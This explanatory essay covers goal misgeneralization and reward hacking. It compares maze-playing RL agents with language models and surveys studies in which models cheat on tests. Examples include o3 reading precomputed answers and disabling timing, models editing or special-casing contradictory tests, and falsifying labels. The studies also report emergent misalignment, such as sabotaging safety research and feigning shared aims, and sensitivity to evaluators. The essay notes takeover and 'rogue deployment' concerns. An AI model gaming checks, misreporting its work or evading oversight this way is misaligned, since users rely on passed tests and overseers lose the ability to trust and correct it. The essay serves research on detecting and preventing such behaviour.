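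Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as only a possible case of goal misgeneralization. This language model, trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative even when that was harmful, because few of its training questions were harmful. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured such advice. If so, the model had learned what it was trained to do. The researchers also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

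### Predicting and preventing the wrong goal

Brown and Young (2026) later studied which of several possible goals an agent will learn, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

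Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had something like stable preferences over colours and shapes, even in combinations they had never seen.

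Shape usually mattered more than colour, but one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time.

The order of training also mattered. Agents went on valuing features from the first round even when the second round no longer rewarded them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more important and the new one gained less value than it would have without the overlap. The learning rule in the example of the boy and his sister produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent first learns to find a red ring, so that "red" and "ring" each reach a value of 0.5. It then learns to find a red cross. "Red" already predicts half the reward, so "red" and "cross" split the other half, and "red" ends at 0.75 and "cross" at 0.25. "Ring" stays at 0.5 because it never appears in the second round.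 If the second object had been a black cross, "cross" would have reached 0.5.

If this rule held in families, descent would gain little value. A boy is attached to the girl in his house long before he understands where babies come from, so the concept of descent would have little reward left to explain. Something else, such as social norms or an innate response, would then have to explain why Tony welcomed Claire. But Brown and Young's results come from simple mazes, and a child's later experiences may bring new rewards that the early attachment does not predict.

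Research on remedies has focused on what share of training levels must separate the proxy from the target. The 2% that worked for CoinRun is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes tests with shares from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed about 10% when the proxy was a corner of the maze or a supply of keys, and about 1% when it was a dish that usually had the cheese on it.

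A simple calculation shows why rare exceptions teach so little. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner still earns 99% of the possible reward. Any training procedure that stops within 2% of the best possible score may produce that agent. The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, defined as

regret = best possible reward − reward the agent earns.

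Going to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is not. A program that selects levels for high regret will keep presenting levels with the cheese elsewhere, so going to the corner will no longer be rewarded. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the proxy from the target. The strongest method also edited levels to create similar ones and had access to the best possible score for each. It performed well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the proxy from the target.

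Developers usually won't know the best possible score. In keys and chests, a version of the same method that estimated it from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training. High scores were rare in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the best possible score there and chose the wrong levels.

All of these methods also need a correct reward once the proxy and target have separated. The 2023 CoinRun paper describes an algorithm that kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, received no rewards there, and still came to pursue the coin. This approach would be more useful where nobody can supply the right answer.

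### Language models and tests they can cheat

Unlike the agents in CoinRun, which had a correct training signal, language models often have an incorrect one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Researchers have also given models flawed tests to see what else the models learn from cheating on them.

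In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this kind. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models first learned how to cheat on programming tasks, either from their instructions or from invented documents added to their training data. They then practised programming tasks where cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in situations unrelated to programming. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, they sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

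When MacDiarmid and colleagues wrote training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not become broadly misaligned. This method is called inoculation prompting. The result also fits Marks and colleagues' explanation of the insecure-code experiments, since cheating with permission suggests an obedient author.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work with publicly available models. All of them learned to cheat when their instructions described the possible cheats, even though the instructions also forbade cheating. Their misconduct beyond this cheating was inconsistent. In one test, the model played a trading assistant whose programme would expand if another human manager broke the rules, and it could invent a violation. A 7-billion-parameter model did so in 65% of trials after one training run and 39%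 after another. Across all the tests, that model's misconduct rates averaged only 12.8% and 10.0%, and one larger model's rate hardly rose after it learned to cheat from its instructions.

They also found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting, and models that had received such prompts had the highest rates on two of their tests. But they ran this comparison with a penalty for diverging from the original model, and later runs suggested that the penalty had itself reduced misalignment, leaving less for the prompts to prevent.

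Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with tests changed so that correct code would fail, like the faulty test in the opening example. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, unless their instructions called cheating acceptable, in which case they scored about the same as models that never cheated.

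The researchers then tested whether they could give a model this reassurance in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to defend this view in conversation, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had not read the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

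Documents that linked cheating to an unrelated trait did work. A model that had read that cheats prefer to judge actions by their consequences reasoned this way more often once it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than they can overcome an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and developers might achieve more with better documents or more training. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on what a system says it believes. Sexual aversion between people who grew up together may similarly persist even when they know they are unrelated.

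Inoculation prompting can also leave misalignment hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the models trained to write insecure code for users who had asked for it. As in the original study, these models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, as the training requests had, a GPT-4.1 model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though a GPT-4o model did so only 0.3% of the time.

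A trigger can work even if it has the wrong meaning. In another experiment, the training answers matched details of Hitler's life, and the instructions were to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without any instructions, the trained models rarely claimed to be Hitler. They often did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because the wording resembled the training instructions. The models could read the new instruction, but they responded to its form and largely ignored its meaning.

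Some of these effects weakened when a model learned from answers it had written itself. A GPT-4.1 model trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when given the exact training instructions again, down from 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer produced any misaligned answers.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes changing the description by labelling training examples according to how developers evaluated them, instead of excusing cheating, so that the model can learn how good behaviour relates to weak and stronger evaluations. The method has had only two small trials so far. The equivalent for a child would be learning early which signs of kinship people can trust.

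### Looking inside the network

If an agent's behaviour leaves its goal uncertain, researchers can examine its network. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The researchers showed the critic 950 images with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no detectable difference.

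The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood beside the final wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this agent to explain goal misgeneralization, and describes it as going to the coin's original location, which fits the critic better than the actor.

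Another approach is to build a network that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose decisions form a tree of simple rules. The agent trained in a room where the goal and the lava never moved, and its rules showed that it had learned only how to cross that room. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as the rules had suggested it would. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, but by Langosco's and Shah's definitions, an agent that gets stuck has lost its ability and has not shown that it is pursuing another goal.

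The maze-solving mouse's network does represent the target. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies channels, groups of internal values laid out like a map, that track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these values with ones recorded in a different maze, giving the network a false signal about where the cheese was. When the false signal put the cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right, where the cheese had been during training.

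So the network had both information about the cheese and a tendency to go to the old corner, and finding the cheese channels alone would not have shown which would determine where the mouse went. A mouse that had learned to avoid cheese would need the same channels. As with kinship, detecting something is separate from valuing it. In the earlier notation, better information improves the probabilities in E[u(X)] but leaves u unchanged. A system that cheats on a test may even need a better understanding of what the test was meant to measure than an honest system does, because it has to avoid getting caught.

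Changing a representation and observing the effect is therefore more informative than finding one, but it still does not show what the system values. If the mouse had followed the false signal, it might have valued the cheese itself or used the cheese to find something else.

The same caution applies to language models. Researchers often use probes, simple programs trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal values. Jose and Stastny cite work in which beliefs implanted by invented documents often looked much like genuine knowledge inside the network. Their own experiment shows that such a belief can fail to control what a model learns later. They also cite a 2025 study by Miles Wang and colleagues, which found internal features that correspond to misaligned characters and control emergent misalignment. A feature that controls behaviour in many situations is better evidence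 of a motive than one that only carries information, but it may represent a character the model is playing rather than anything the character wants.

### What the agents could not be told

The experiments correspond only loosely to the disclosure, counterfeit and substitution tests.

| Experiment | Nearest test | Result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of a level without a coin | Counterfeit | The agent accepts it | Whether it can recognise a coin elsewhere |
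| A new coin in every level | Substitution | The agent does not mind | Nothing in training could have attached it to one coin |
| A guide that leads to penalties | Disclosure | The agent keeps following | Whether it understands what the penalties mean |
| A false signal about the cheese | Counterfeit | The mouse usually goes to the old corner | Whether the signal was too unfamiliar to have its usual effect |
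| Instructions that describe cheats and forbid them | Disclosure | The models learn to cheat anyway | What they valued before the reward changed them |

None of these experiments distinguishes valuing a fact from valuing a belief about it. A test of that difference would need to give an agent a chance to change its own beliefs, as in Hibbard's examples, and the agent would need to understand the choice.

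The greatest difficulty is telling the agent the hidden fact. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory and chose each move from the current image alone. An agent told at the start of a level that the coin had moved would have lost that information by the next image. In this respect the agents were more like a gosling following the first large animal it sees than like Tony reading his DNA results. The gosling's behaviour shows which cue it uses, but not what it would do if it knew that the animal was not its mother, because it cannot know that.

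Adding a memory would not be enough, because the agent would also have to learn what the message "the coin is not at the end" meant, most obviously by playing levels where the coin was somewhere else. Those same levels teach an agent to pursue the coin, and including them as just 2% of the training levels was enough to change the result. Teaching the agent to understand the disclosure would therefore probably change the goal that researchers wanted to test.

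People avoid this problem because they can learn what "not your sister" means from other families and from stories, even if their own family was never in doubt. In the same way, language models can learn from text what a faulty test is before anyone rewards them for passing one.

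## Language models that know the score and the task differ

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task on which OpenAI's model o3 cheated and then admitted it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code calculated the correct answer, compared o3's answer with it and measured how long o3's program took. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring code had already calculated and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

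Nobody could tell the agents in CoinRun that the coin had moved. o3, by contrast, could state that the score no longer matched the task, and it had still pursued the score. But METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict, not that it had thought about the user's wishes while writing the code. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted.

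Cheating was rare in most of METR's tests. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mainly software tasks, though METR may have missed some cases. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate above 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this was because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea.

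METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When told that the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks it could probably tell that this story was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated as the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late.

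### Tests that contradict the instructions

It can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by changing tests so that correct code would fail them. For example, a test might require a program that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. The researchers told models to follow the written description of the task when it conflicted with the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated.

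The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. When the prompt said only to follow the description and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time on problems with contradictory tests. A stricter prompt told them to look for faulty tests, and to stop and explain the fault if they found one. GPT-5's rate then fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

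Strict instructions worked less well on SWE-bench, where models repair real software that spans many files. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests under the strict prompt, compared with 66% under a looser one. When the researchers changed a single expected answer instead, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

Many of the cheats obeyed the instructions literally. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes left the tests alone but wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions had forbidden.

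Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a phrase they could use to end the task at once and call for a human. GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The strict prompt already included an instruction to stop if they found a fault, but the program running the models had kept returning failed tests and prompting another attempt. At least some of the cheating therefore happened because the models had no easy way to stop.

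Models also cheat in this way on tasks other than coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tests in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a customer service model had to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it withheld the link from angry customers. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a better assistant. All the leading models tested cheated in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most often, and two Claude models cheated least often.

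The researchers also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by using reinforcement learning to train the first to reason. The second model's cheating rate was 32% to 170% higher than the first's in every pair. Across the pairs, the average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw, or allowing them to give up, reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it.

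### Four explanations

A model that can say what the user wants but cheats anyway may value the score. Or it may value the task but cheat because it is following a habit from training, misreading what the user wants, or playing a character that the situation seems to call for.

Misreading the instructions probably explains some of the cheating. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench told models to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. A programmer who wrote a special case for the faulty test might sincerely believe the client wanted a pass. The sharp fall in cheating under the strict prompt fits this explanation, but o3's ten admissions and its cheating after METR told it not to cheat do not.

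Habit could explain those cases. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so it must have learned to cheat earlier. In a task about programming contests, o3 often wrote code to read the official answers, although nobody had supplied any. METR thinks o3 may have learned this in training, where looking for the answers had earned reward. The large increase in coding settings also suggests habit, since developers train reasoning models heavily on code. But the same training could instead have taught the models to value a high score.

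The role explanation draws on Marks and colleagues' idea that a model takes on whichever character best fits the text. A task with a visible scoring program resembles a puzzle where players are supposed to look for loopholes. METR considers this explanation possible, especially for cybersecurity tasks, where the model has to break into something anyway. o3's cheating in the scientific story is only weak evidence against it, because a model that recognised the story as fiction could still have treated the task as a game.

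The four explanations predict different responses when researchers change what the model believes.

| Explanation | The user's wishes become clear | The model believes nobody will score the work | The model believes the grader and the user want opposite things |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values the score | Keeps cheating, unless it expects the grader to notice | Stops cheating | Sides with the grader |
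| It follows a habit | May keep cheating | Keeps cheating | Mostly acts as before |
| It misreads the request | Stops cheating | Changes little | Sides with the user |
| It plays a role | Stops if its character would | Depends on the character | Sides with whomever its character serves |

The last explanation is hard to rule out, because a model playing an ambitious exam candidate would act like a model that valued the score. Researchers could keep the task and the grader the same but change the character, for example from a contestant in a hacking competition to an engineer at a hospital. If the model's behaviour changed with the character even though it expected the same grading, the role would explain the behaviour better than the score would.

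### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that corresponds to the last column of the table. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

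Telling a model what the grader prefers is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, a model followed the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what each party wanted but never showed an AI system acting on it.

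Researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred one of two equivalent ways of writing a list in Python and that users preferred the other. The second copy learned the reverse. If both copies wrote lists the way they had learned the grader preferred, the grader's preference had more influence on them than the users' preference did.

The design needs the parties' preferences to conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would agree with the law, and adopted the style. A model that wanted to help users could similarly treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users want.

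The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

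| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

We can compare the two versions using odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). For the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87 / 0.13 ≈ 6.7 in the first condition and 0.09 / 0.91 ≈ 0.10 in the second. The belief that the grader rewarded completion therefore made the odds about 68 times as high for the late version, but only doubled them for the early version.

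Habit alone can't explain the late version's behaviour, because a fixed habit of using the tool would not depend on what the grader rewards. Misreading is also unlikely, since the documents described what the leadership wanted and the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict before the model broke the promise. The role explanation is more plausible. The model sometimes described its situation as a training exercise in its reasoning, so it may have been acting as it thought a system in training should.

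Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests were also more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested how two such models, trained by Redwood Research, chose between ways of writing a list. After the models learned to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. The models had practised cheating by editing tests, which the documents never mentioned, so they had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

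This is the best evidence so far that training can make a grader's approval matter to a model in its own right, but it doesn't show why the approval matters. The model might want high reward for its own sake, or it might want to avoid further training that would change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. The experiment also changed only beliefs, so it can't show whether the model wants to earn a high reward or only to believe that it has. A counterfeit test would offer the model a convincing but false report of a perfect score.

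The versions of o3 in this experiment were never released, and the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But newer models provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that reducing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. As with the mouse and its cheese, changing the representation is more informative than only finding it.

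### Knowing that a sister is not a sister

People can know a fact about kinship without their feelings adjusting to it. Adoptive siblings know that they share no biological parents, but those who have lived together longer still seem to feel more like siblings. Similarly, o3 could say that its plan was not what the user wanted, but it still made such plans.

The explanations for o3's behaviour have rough counterparts in a family. A man who learns that his sister was adopted might stay close to her because he values their shared childhood, because he is used to treating her as a sister, or because his family expects him to act as a brother. In both cases, a researcher can't tell much about the motive from what the man or the model knows, and has to change one factor at a time to identify it.

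But the man could also love her for herself, and the explanations for the model include nothing like this. It would be strange to suppose that o3 was attached to a particular scoring program and would have minded if it were replaced.

Keeping that love is usually not wrong. The man never promised to love his sister only if they shared parents, and his affection deceives nobody. Joan, too, would have wronged no one by feeling the same about Jessica as before. But when a model accepts a programming task, the user relies on the result and will take a passed test as a sign that the code works, so the user has reason to complain if the code is broken.

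The model also creates the false sign itself, whereas nobody in Tony's family faked Jessica's place in it. A closer human counterpart to o3 would be a man who forges a DNA report to inherit from a stranger and admits, when asked, that they are not related. Most people would conclude that he wanted the inheritance, not that he was confused about kinship.

Finally, a person who learns that a sibling is unrelated carries that knowledge into everything they do afterwards. A language model's knowledge may influence its answer to a direct question but have little effect when it writes code. o3's admissions may therefore show less about its motives than the same words from a person would.

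### Christiano's warning and the newest models

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he also said that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

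Christiano thinks fixing flawed rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he told Patel that no single current approach has a better-than-even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Several evaluations support his claim about grading. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error so wide that METR considered none of the figures reliable. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes another METR test, in which an Anthropic agent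 used a workaround despite explicit instructions not to.

None of this establishes Christiano's timetable, which also depends on how quickly models become more capable and whether a system that cheats on tests would want anything outside them. But METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", where they would run without humans knowing.

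There is also evidence that models often do the intended task when a shortcut is available. The strongest comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and placed a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the models were not supposed to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks when training Astra but says it did not build training tasks to match this test, so the training seems to have carried over to a new situation.

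Astra improved less on some other tests. In simulated offices, Sol tried to get round barriers such as "access denied" messages in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Other developers' models also cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's cheating rates on impossible coding problems as 37.5% and 20.0% under two conditions, the lowest of any model in the comparison.

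Astra's results did not reassure Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Transformer quotes him as saying that when specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to almost zero, this suggests "papering over specific problems" without changing the drives behind them. On this view, Astra might still value the grade and have learned only which shortcuts graders punish. OpenAI's test can't rule this out, because a model that valued the grade would also avoid the forbidden system if it suspected a trap.

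Two outside evaluations in the system card show how much Astra's behaviour depends on what it knows. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation that seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. This suggests that Astra often treated the lack of a prohibition as permission, which supports the misreading explanation. But in every run that the institute checked for this, Astra thought about the limits of its task, and it often went beyond them anyway. It also often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed the targets were real.

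In Apollo Research's test, Astra labelled data for a simulated study of the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at the earlier rate. A model that cared only about its grade would have had no reason to respond to this explanation, unless it took it as a hint about the grading. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo does not regard the low rate of misconduct as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

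METR had anticipated this difficulty when it tested Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, that model might have learned to avoid detection. Visible reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence about goals, because OpenAI found that Astra can do much more without it than earlier models could and has more control over what its reasoning shows.
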